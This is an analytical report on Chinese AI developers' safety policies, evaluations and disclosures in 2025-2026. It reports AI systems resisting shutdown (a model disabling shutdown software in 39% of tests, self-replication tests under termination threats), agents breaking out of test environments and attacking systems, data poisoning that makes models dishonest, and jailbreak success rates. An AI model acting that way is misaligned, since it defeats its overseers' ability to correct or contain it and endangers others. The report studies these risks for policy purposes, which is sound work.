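If the red line for self-replication were a model copying itself to outside servers without help, the yellow line might be a model that can complete most of the steps in a test. The yellow line would give the developer time to restrict the model before it crossed the red line.

The zones resemble a Western safety framework more closely than DeepSeek's tiers do. A model stays in the red zone even if a rival publishes a more dangerous one, and the response can include stopping development. The idea comes from the "45-degree law" of Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, who argues that safety should improve in proportion to ability, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of the two.

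The laboratory has also tested models against these lines. Its first report, in July 2025, covered 18 models and placed all of them in the green or yellow zones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February for five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. It lists 13 models available by the end of January, eight Chinese and five American. The Chinese models come from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Z.ai, Tencent and Alibaba, and none come from DeepSeek.

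| Area | What the researchers tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Whether models could break into servers to find a hidden piece of text, and carry out complete attacks in 32 mock environments | In the hidden-text tasks, models solved easy and medium problems quickly but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from errors |
| Persuasion | Whether one model could change another's opinions in conversation | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones; a protective training method cut the shift in opinion by up to 62% |
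| Deception | Whether a little bad training data makes a model dishonest | Contaminating 1% to 5% of the data was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether agents become less safe as they build up memories and make their own tools | Agents kept some unsafe habits, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection |

For self-replication, the team added a test in which a model faces repeated threats of termination and might copy itself to another machine to survive.

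The finding on deception is especially relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. If a small amount of bad data can make a model broadly dishonest, a developer's tests before release are a weaker guide to the versions other people make later. The cyber results are more outdated. Within six months of the report, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, which took far more planning and persistence than the report found in its hidden-text tasks.

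Liu and colleagues summarise their 2026 findings area by area without saying which zone each model falls into. A developer reading the summary would learn that reasoning models have become more persuasive, but not whether its own model should be restricted under the framework.

There is no public sign that any company has adopted the Shanghai framework as its own policy. METR found no framework from a Chinese developer in December 2025, five months after the Shanghai framework came out. DeepSeek has come closest since then, because its policy reportedly refers to the Shanghai framework's categories of red lines. But DeepSeek sorts its models by comparing them with rivals' models, so it seems to have borrowed part of the list of dangers and designed its own procedure.

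A prominent Chinese laboratory had already published a set of thresholds in the framework, so other Chinese developers did not have to translate an American policy or invent their own. This weakens one possible explanation for why some of them have not published policies. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute. Chinese testers therefore had access to some of the same tools as their Western counterparts.

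### Benchmarks and monitoring

In 2024, CAICT and the Alliance launched the AI Safety Benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. CAICT describes it as a way to test content safety, data security and ethics, including in models that turn text into images or images into text. For tests of dangerous abilities, CAICT's own examples are METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry group.

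In 2025, the published results narrowed to hallucinations and the security of coding models. Version 2.0 of the benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as for agents and specific industries such as energy and finance. This broader scope is progress, but the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these subjects, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would run the other tests and publish the results. Until then, the benchmark won't show outsiders how models perform on the rest.

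CAICT acknowledges that the industry has no authoritative common system for such tests, that testers use different methods and data, and that their results are hard to compare. A developer could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on another even if neither tester made a mistake.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is closer to the concerns of Western frameworks. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, assessed models from 15 developers for risks from cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats and loss of control. The platform gives each model a Risk Index in each area, where a higher number means more risk. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the GPT and Claude families scored consistently low in all four. These are among the most capable models in the world, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability.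 Risk scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then fell in areas including cyberattacks.

Over the preceding year, the highest Risk Index on record had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures are easy to misread because they track a cumulative maximum:

M(t) = the highest Risk Index of any model released up to date t

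This number can never fall. If the record is 40 and a new model scores 52.4, M rises by 31%. If every developer then halves the risk of its next model, M stays at 52.4. The figures show that the worst models had become riskier, which matters a great deal if people can download them, but not that the typical model had.

Results became more mixed in 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the platform's first-quarter report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and an August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase might come from changes to the tests, since the update followed so soon after the new version.

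Much of what outsiders know about Chinese frontier testing comes through one organisation, Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, runs the monitoring platform and publishes the newsletter that reports on both. It is well informed, but it has an interest in showing that the work matters.

### From a test score to a decision

A bad test score may have few consequences. In its tests for the first quarter of 2026, CAICT found that agents running on users' own devices seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. CAICT published the results without naming the products.

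Suppose one of those agents carried out 30 of 100 malicious tasks. Its developer could repair it, leave it unchanged, or release a more powerful version the following week without breaking any rule of the benchmark. Customers could not switch to a safer product because they would not know which agent had failed. If the developer had a safety framework that barred it from releasing any agent that carried out more than 10 of the 100 tasks, it would have to hold this one back. If it published the framework and released the agent anyway, outsiders could ask why.

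DeepSeek's policy links a benchmark to consequences, at least on paper. IT之家 describes three tiers in which comparison with other models serves as the benchmark, and the conditions for release depend on the result.

Concordia AI names model families in its test results, so even without a company policy, a developer with a poor result could lose customers or attract a regulator's attention. The fall in DeepSeek's risk scores after their early spike might partly reflect this pressure, though the company could have improved its safeguards for other reasons. Such pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation abroad, and outsiders still can't know in advance what a company will do.

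A developer could connect the existing tests to its own decisions with little extra work, by stating which score on CAICT's benchmark or Concordia AI's index would make it delay a release. There is no public record of any of the 22 signatories doing so.

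## Does competition explain the difference?

Competition explains little about whether developers publish a policy, though it explains a good deal about what they promise in one. People who blame competition for the missing Chinese policies usually mean one of four things, each of which predicts something different.

| Explanation | Reasoning | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up | A model weaker than those already available adds little danger | Developers publish as they approach the frontier |
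| Scarce resources | Developers short of chips and staff cut back on safety work | The best-resourced developers publish first |
| Open weights | A developer that attracts users with downloadable models loses some of them by withholding one | Developers of closed models publish before developers of open ones |
| Rivalry | A developer that restrains itself alone loses ground to the others | Developers publish together or under legal pressure, and leave themselves a way out |

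### Catching up with the frontier

Transformer criticised DeepSeek for releasing V3.2 without mentioning safety tests, but added that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. A developer that believes this about its own models may see little point in a policy on catastrophic risks.

Estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones vary widely. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, judged that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead". That same month, DeepSeek placed its own V3.2 slightly behind the best American models. Both assessments predate Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the other leading models of 2026.

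DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a much larger gap in a meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript spread online in July, and an investor in DeepSeek confirmed it to the Chinese journalists 李 and 温 (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026). Liang said that the world's largest models used about 800 billion parameters per token, while the largest Chinese ones used only tens of billions. He said that training a model of that size would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and that DeepSeek could not afford it.

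The rule of thumb for training compute shows what this means. A Chinese model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. For a model of the size Liang described, trained on the same data, the figure is:

6 × (800 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 16 times as much, but Liang was estimating the size of his rivals' models from outside. Size is also a poor guide to ability, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when it matched much of the competition with a modest training budget.

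Comparisons of test results cover only the models that outsiders can use, so they miss any that a company has not released.

Even a reliable estimate would not settle how much danger a model adds, because that depends on what criminals can already use. Suppose again that the best closed model can break into 85 of 100 mock networks, the best downloadable model 60 and a new Chinese model 70. The new model is well behind the best closed model, but the closed model refuses many requests and its developer bans suspicious accounts. A criminal may therefore get more help from the new model if its developer publishes the weights. DeepSeek accepts this point in its policy, which would require extra checks before the release of a model like this.

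The catching-up explanation doesn't fit the timing of publication well. Cohere, Naver and G42 all had frameworks by March 2025, although none was a leading developer of frontier models. DeepSeek had one of the world's best models in January 2025 but published no framework for almost two years. According to Graylin and colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was strong enough in July 2026 to fuel an American debate about Chinese open-weight models, yet Moonshot is not known to have published a policy.

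Cohere, Naver and G42 had promised to publish when they signed the Seoul commitments, so they had a reason to do so whether or not their models had caught up with the leading ones. Catching up might matter more for developers that made no such promise, but DeepSeek is the only one of them to have published so far, and one case is not enough to tell.

### Scarce computing power and staff

Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe. They argued that developers short of computing power have less of it for testing and are more likely to cut corners. They said that if the US government really cared about safety, it would let China have more chips.

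Chinese developers do face a shortage of computing power. Practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese developers still train their leading models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad, and their engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. Liang called computing power the biggest constraint on DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

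The people making this argument also want the restrictions lifted, so it deserves some caution. More chips would not necessarily mean more testing. Liang told investors that only a lack of computing power stopped DeepSeek from building larger models, so DeepSeek would probably use most of any additional chips for training.

Writing a policy takes little work compared with carrying it out. METR offers a free example to adapt, and DeepSeek's published summary is 12 pages long, according to ChinaTechNews. A few people could draft something similar in weeks, though they might need longer to get the company's leaders to agree to it.

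Testing costs more, but the computing power it takes is small compared with training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a developer has its 50-billion-parameter model attempt 10,000 dangerous tasks, using a million tokens on each:

2 × (50 × 10⁹) × (10⁴ × 10⁶) = 10²¹ operations

Training the model took about 9,000 times as much compute as the tests. A test programme a hundred times larger would need only about 1% of the training compute. The real share would be somewhat higher, because chips work less efficiently when a model generates text and because testers may retrain the model to remove its refusals. Even so, a shortage of chips alone is unlikely to prevent this kind of testing.

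A shortage of specialist staff, such as biologists who can judge a model's advice on pathogens, is probably a tighter constraint. But Z.ai reported having 20 to 30 technical staff on its safety teams and published no framework. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can afford to hire far more people than most start-ups, and they haven't published one either.

DeepSeek also took on new safety work while it was short of chips. ChinaTechNews reports that, besides testing models without their online safeguards, the company will keep the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. In each model card, DeepSeek will state the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing the model. It had recently raised outside money for the first time, at a valuation of about $52 billion, so it may have found this work easier to take on than a year earlier.

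Scarce resources could still indirectly discourage a developer from publishing a policy. If a company has done few tests, a detailed policy would draw attention to the ones it skipped. The company might then prefer not to publish one, even though writing it would take very little money or staff time.

### A business built on open weights

Exame notes that many companies choose Chinese models because they can run them on their own computers. A bank in São Paulo, for example, can download DeepSeek's model and use it without sending customers' data to China. If DeepSeek offered its next model only through its own servers, the bank might switch to a downloadable model from Alibaba or Moonshot, which Inc. Russia mentions as alternatives. DeepSeek could therefore lose some users by promising to withhold dangerous models.

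But those users bring DeepSeek little direct income. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* explains that DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs DeepSeek's models on its own computers, because their licence allows free commercial use. Most of DeepSeek's revenue comes from businesses that pay to use the models on its servers.

Liang told investors that openness does not hurt this business as long as DeepSeek keeps its prices low. DeepSeek sets prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months, which he said amounts to a profit of about six times the cost. Other companies can download the same model and sell access to it, but he said they could not match DeepSeek's costs.

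Suppose processing a batch of text costs DeepSeek 1 yuan and costs another company 20. If DeepSeek charges 7 yuan, the other company cannot compete. If DeepSeek charges 101 yuan, for a profit of a hundred times its cost, the other company can offer the same model for 30 and take the customers. Openness therefore limits how much DeepSeek can charge. Withholding the weights would remove that limit, so a closed model might earn DeepSeek more money in the short run.

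A promise to withhold weights would mainly limit DeepSeek's reach and disrupt its founder's plans. Liang called openness the company's original intention and said anyone who tried to keep the benefits of AI for themselves would be left behind by history. He told investors DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open. He also thought Z.ai published its weights somewhat reluctantly. If he is right, Z.ai may depend on openness to win users, and a promise to withhold weights could hurt it more than it would hurt DeepSeek.

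Withholding weights can also reduce safety. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, defenders used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because a closed American model had refused to help with cyber defence, according to Graylin and colleagues. A developer could reasonably worry that a strict policy would keep useful tools from defenders.

Seven months after Liang spoke to investors, DeepSeek set conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights. This qualified his position but did not reverse it, since the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and did not close any model. The promise also restricts DeepSeek little for now, because few of its models should reach the tier with the strictest conditions while it trails the best closed models. If DeepSeek catches up, the promise will restrict it more, because it might then have to withhold its best models.

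Dependence on open weights does not seem to explain why some developers have not published policies. If it did, DeepSeek should have been among the last to publish. Meta also published a framework while it was committed to open release. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed, which laboratory leaders in Shanghai described as a business decision, so it would give up less by promising to withhold dangerous weights. It has still not published a policy.

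### Rivalry and the weakened American pledges

Chinese developers face strong competition at home. Liang told investors that China had too many companies building general-purpose models, and that two large companies and two small ones would probably be enough. The field is already shrinking. Graylin and colleagues report that exhibitors at the Shanghai conference showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later. In this market, a start-up that delays its best model by three months may permanently lose customers.

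American developers compete fiercely too, and the leading ones published frameworks before any law required it. Rivalry therefore does not prevent publication. But as the competition continued, Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves more room to respond to rivals, as successive versions of their own policies show:

| Policy | Position on rivals |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | Promised to pause whenever its models outran its safety procedures, with an exception for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI recklessly |
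| Anthropic, version 2.0, October 2024 | Said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause, and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor |

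OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its own safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's change in version 3.0 went further because it affected a commitment the company had once presented as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy still commits Anthropic to disclosure, since published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports replaced the old structure. Outsiders may therefore learn more about its models but have less assurance that it will stop building them.

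A simple calculation suggests why companies made these promises early and weakened them later. The expected cost of a promise to pause is roughly:

expected cost = chance that the promise forces a delay × length of the delay × loss per month

Suppose a delay would last three months and cost $100 million a month. If the promise has a 2% chance of forcing that delay, the expected cost is $6 million, which a company might accept for the sake of its reputation. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost is $150 million. In 2023 the thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities seemed fairly distant. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking as High for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Besides responding to rivalry, a company may change its policy because it finds the original thresholds too vague to apply.

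Competition is a weak explanation for why some leading Chinese developers published no responsible scaling policies before 2026. A developer whose models were far from any dangerous threshold could have promised to pause with little risk of falling behind its rivals. Competition becomes a stronger explanation as Chinese models improve, because a new policy is then more likely to force a delay soon after publication.

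DeepSeek committed itself before its Chinese rivals did, but it reduced the disadvantage of going first by making part of its commitment depend on what they do. Its tiers are relative, so its requirements can fall automatically when a rival publishes a stronger model. OpenAI would have to announce and justify an adjustment, while DeepSeek would only have to compare the models again.

DeepSeek may also be able to take more commercial risk than other start-ups. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, and says that investors expect the state to support it. Liang told investors that the company was still very far from focusing fully on making money. Moonshot and MiniMax may be less able to accept a delay, though the companies' private finances are hard to compare.

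Rivalry between China and the United States can also weaken safety in both. Transformer argued that DeepSeek's apparent failure to test V3.2 strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners and for Washington to restrict chip exports further. If Chinese developers respond to tighter restrictions by testing less, each country gives the other a reason to continue. A published policy could interrupt this pattern, but only if rivals believed it.

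### The evidence from autumn 2026

DeepSeek's policy supports the idea that developers judge danger partly by what others already offer. So does Moonshot's October statement that it aimed not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. But neither shows that a smaller gap caused either company to act, because in the same months official warnings about AI were growing stronger and the government was drafting its export controls.

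Events in the autumn also weakened the claim that no developer will restrain itself alone. OpenAI paused some internal training, and Anthropic postponed training its next model even though, nine months earlier, it had dropped its general promise to pause. But 刘 reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on the use of AI to build more capable AI, which suggests that he did not want to rely on each developer's restraint.

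The effect of scarce resources remains untested. No known case shows whether a Chinese developer would expand its safety tests after receiving a large new supply of chips. DeepSeek's new funding came too close to the other changes of 2026 for anyone to isolate its effect.

It is also unknown whether DeepSeek will withhold a model in its top tier when it cannot show a sufficient safety margin and Alibaba or Moonshot is ready to publish a similar one.

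## Do Chinese developers assess severe risks without publishing the results?

Some Chinese developers probably do, though outsiders know little about how thorough the work is. The evidence for 2025 is mainly one press report about DeepSeek and what Z.ai told outside reviewers about its safety staff and policy. In 2026, Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each took steps to review or reduce the hacking abilities of a new model. This suggests that at least some of them had tested for those abilities, but they published only part of what they found.

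A developer that publishes no test results for severe risks may not have tested, or it may have kept the results private. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has tested. If developers that test publish their results 90% of the time, the absence of published results lowers that estimate to about 9%. If they publish only 10% of the time, it lowers the estimate to about 47%.

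Leading Chinese developers have seldom published safety results, but this could be because few of them run tests or because many test in private. Any direct evidence of private testing is therefore more informative than the scarcity of published results.

### The report of a private evaluation at DeepSeek

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks. The report, which Chang and Hsiao summarise in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relied on unnamed sources and did not give the scope or date of the evaluation. DeepSeek could not be reached for comment.

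The evaluation reportedly covered risks to public safety and social stability. Those risks could include biological weapons and cyberattacks, but "social stability" could also cover the political content that Chinese regulators already make companies test for. The work might have taken a few days or several months. DeepSeek did have a specific danger to look for, because Shanghai AI Lab had tested versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight.

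Z.ai's statements to the Future of Life Institute about its safety staff and alert policy are somewhat better evidence, because the company made them under its own name. But they do not show which tests the staff ran.

### What DeepSeek published about R1

DeepSeek did publish safety tests that September, in the journal *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built R1 and summarises its safety. A longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains the details.

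DeepSeek tested R1 alone and with the controls of its online service. Those controls check each query against a list of keywords. If they find a match, they send the conversation to another DeepSeek model along with 11 safety standards, and the service can withdraw an answer that breaks any of them. The standards forbid help with hacking, weapons and controlled biochemicals, as well as profanity and risky investment tips.

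For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions on each of 28 subjects, such as terrorism, cybercrime, discrimination and marital ethics, and used each question in Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. It then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek repeated the test with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. Jailbreaks are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training.

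| Model | Unsafe answers to ordinary questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with online controls | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The controls work well against jailbreaks, mostly because the service refuses 87.3% of those requests. But people who download R1 get the model without these controls (the first row), unless they follow DeepSeek's advice and build similar ones. Guo and colleagues rate the safety of R1 without the controls as moderate and comparable with GPT-4o's. That is fair for ordinary questions, but when jailbreaks were used, R1 without the controls gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o.

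Like the tests for a Chinese filing, these tests count forbidden answers and do not measure how much an answer would help an attacker. Guo and colleagues warn that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning could make those plans more workable. But a vague, unworkable plan and a detailed, workable one each count as one unsafe answer, so if DeepSeek's next model wrote much better plans equally often, its score would not change.

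On HarmBench, one of six public safety tests that DeepSeek used, R1 on its own scored only 35%. DeepSeek attributed the weak result to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". A model can therefore score badly on a safety test because it reproduces song lyrics. DeepSeek reported no test of whether R1 could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, or whether it could copy itself to another server.

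At least part of the work was also done too late to influence the release. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 and collected some of the comparison results in April.

The paper still shows that at least one Chinese developer has published bad news about its own model. DeepSeek reported in one of the world's best-known journals that R1 gave unsafe answers about 86% of the time to prompts designed to trick it. Peer review may have encouraged this disclosure, since reviewers can ask for details that a company would leave out of a product announcement.

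### The silence about V3.2

The publication Transformer found no safety evaluations in the system card for DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025. DeepSeek had already published a long safety report on R1, so the omission was not due to inexperience in testing a model for unsafe answers and writing up the results.

R1's test results appeared months after the model, so a release without test results does not prove that DeepSeek did no testing. But results published after release are of limited use for an open-weight model.

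DeepSeek probably ran content tests on V3.2 if it offered the model through its Chinese chatbot, given the rules for public services. It is much less certain that DeepSeek tested V3.2 for severe risks. The only sign that it did is the anonymous report from three months earlier, which may have been about other models.

### Explanations for keeping results private

Chang and Hsiao attribute two explanations to unnamed experts, official caution and fear of losing the market's confidence. A third explanation draws on Sarah Sun's point that American companies publish partly to support fundraising. All these people are outside the companies, and none cites an internal document or a developer's own account of its reasons.

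Official caution is a plausible reason for companies to withhold results, but it would discourage them from publishing bad results about particular models more than from discussing the danger in general. The state's own AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control, so a company takes little risk by repeating the general warning. If it reports finding signs of loss of control in its own chatbot, however, it gives the regulator a reason to delay the product.

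The explanations based on investors fit some companies better than others. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, so fear of losing outside investors would not explain why it didn't publish a policy in 2025, although it could still have worried about its customers. Sun's argument would explain it, because DeepSeek had little reason to publish without outside investors to impress. DeepSeek published its policy after raising money, which fits Sun's argument but could easily be a coincidence.

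By late 2026 silence had become less attractive. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* reports that Chinese developers had increased their safety disclosures in recent months, amid concern about AI systems escaping human control. Outsiders were also publishing bad news about the models, and a developer that said nothing in response left its customers with only the critics' account. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*.

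Officials had become more open too. In November an official at China's top economic planning agency spoke of a broad consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, and of building security into development. Official caution and companies' fear for their reputations could each explain why companies kept quiet in 2025 and said more in 2026, so the change does not show which mattered more.

### The model releases of 2026

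Four Chinese developers reported safety work on a major model between August and November 2026. "None known" in the table means that no test by an outside organisation had come to light by early December.

| Model | Reported precautions | Results made public | Outside safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August | Security review before releasing the weights | Detailed scores for hacking ability, but no results on safeguards in the model card | None known; US government tests of GLM-5.2 |
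| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Removal of hacking material from training | Scores with and without the precautions | None known; British and US government tests of Kimi K3 |
| Tencent's Hy4, November | Reduced hacking functions | None known | None known |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, November | Removal of offensive hacking material, safeguards against weapons misuse, no release of weights | A general conclusion from internal tests | None known |

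#### Z.ai's GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai wrote in the GLM-5.3 model card that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during this training. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. On another test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 completed 39 of the 869 tasks with a six-hour limit, and GLM-5.3 completed 130 with the same limit. A developer that tests only when it trains a new base model would have missed the whole increase.

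American models remained well ahead at exploiting flaws. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and completed 247 of the ExploitGym tasks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos 5 and GLM-5.3 were about equal at finding flaws.

Z.ai in effect published a dangerous-capability evaluation. It ran the model at maximum effort, with no time limit on one of the tests, and took steps to stop the model from cheating. But it presented the scores as achievements, alongside the model's coding and office-work scores, and did not specify in the card what score would have been too high.

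In practice, Z.ai treated the result as a risk. It held the weights back for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights. It opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws its models had found, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. These steps gave defenders some time to make repairs. The model card contains no results from the review, so readers cannot tell what Z.ai found or whether it changed anything. People later downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times in one month, according to the model's page.

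The closest outside check covers the previous model, GLM-5.2. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the model's safeguards let it help build attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. The new model's safeguards may differ, and its greater hacking ability makes any weakness in them more serious.

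#### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had a clear reason to act before it released K3.1 Pro. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. British and American government testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

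During the work on K3.1 Pro, Moonshot found that hacking material had made its way into the training data and the practice tasks without anyone planning it, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company removed this material and kept the general coding skills. It then compared the model with a similar version that had not had the treatment, using an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws:

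| Version | Score | Shortfall from a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precautions | 90.5% | 9.5 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 19.0 points |

The shortfall doubled, which is a real effect, but if the score is the share of tasks completed, K3.1 Pro still completed about four in five. The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot only slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability.

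This is the most informative result from the four releases, because the comparison isolates the effect of the precautions. The method also suits an open-weight model, because restoring knowledge the model never learned takes suitable data and more work than training away a refusal. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI, called the method a good balance of cost and effectiveness, though not a perfect one.

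When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, nobody outside the company had verified the scores. Anyone with the weights can measure the model's hacking ability on a public test, but to check the effect of the precautions, they would also need a version of the model without them and Moonshot's internal test.

#### Tencent's Hy4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max

Much less is public about Hy4. The Business Times reports that Tencent reduced the model's hacking functions before the November release, but not how or by how much. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a threshold where they could do harm. His remark shows that he took the danger seriously, but it doesn't establish that Tencent had tested for it.

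Tencent had earlier released an open-source preview of Hy4. If that preview still had the functions that Tencent later reduced, people could keep using it.

Alibaba sorted training material by the purpose of each task, keeping what helps people find and fix flaws and removing what concerned attacks, according to Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*. The two kinds of material are hard to separate because defenders and attackers often start by looking for the same flaw. Alibaba also added training to protect against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

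Its internal tests found no evidence of "significant high-risk capabilities". This is the most direct statement from any of the four companies that it had tested for severe risks in general. But without the tests, the scores or a definition of "significant", outsiders cannot tell whether the model was far below a dangerous level or close to it.

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights private, possibly for reasons other than safety. A closed model could earn more, and at 2.4 trillion parameters, Qwen4-Max is large enough to need an export licence under China's draft controls.

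The draft's ban on exporting certain hacking technology also makes the other autumn releases harder to interpret. A company that removes hacking material may be worried about misuse, preparing for the law, or both. Z.ai's review is different because it took place two months before the proposal.

### From one model to the next

These releases provide evidence of work on an actual model, which a policy cannot. Moonshot's two scores are better evidence of its precautions than a promise to take precautions would be. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 came with no results, but it has the advantage of setting conditions for future models.

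If Moonshot's next model scored 88% on the same test after the company had removed the hacking material, readers could not tell from the account of K3.1 Pro whether that score was acceptable. Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability offers some guidance, but it is only an aim, and Moonshot would decide where the frontier lies. The company has not promised to repeat the comparison or to publish the result if it is worse.

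A developer without a standing rule can also choose which results to publish. If it tests five models and reports only on the two that did well, each report may be accurate, but together they give too favourable a picture. Outside tests can partly correct this. For instance, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without special access and found that it disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown.

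Alibaba has promised to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models, so it will face the problem soon. These models will probably be less capable than Qwen4-Max, but users will be able to remove their safeguards. Alibaba has not said whether its reassuring finding covers them, or what result would make it withhold a model's weights.

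## What can comparisons of transparency across countries show?

Comparisons of transparency can show what developers publish. They are much weaker evidence of what developers do in private or how safe their models are. A company can do well in one comparison and badly in another because the criteria differ.

Three comparisons cover leading Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index, the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted published safety results, and researchers at Stanford score how openly companies describe the way they build their models.

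### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, published in July, covers five US companies, three Chinese ones (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and France's Mistral. The Institute chose them mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April, but also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model near the top at that point.

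Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and test results. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release |
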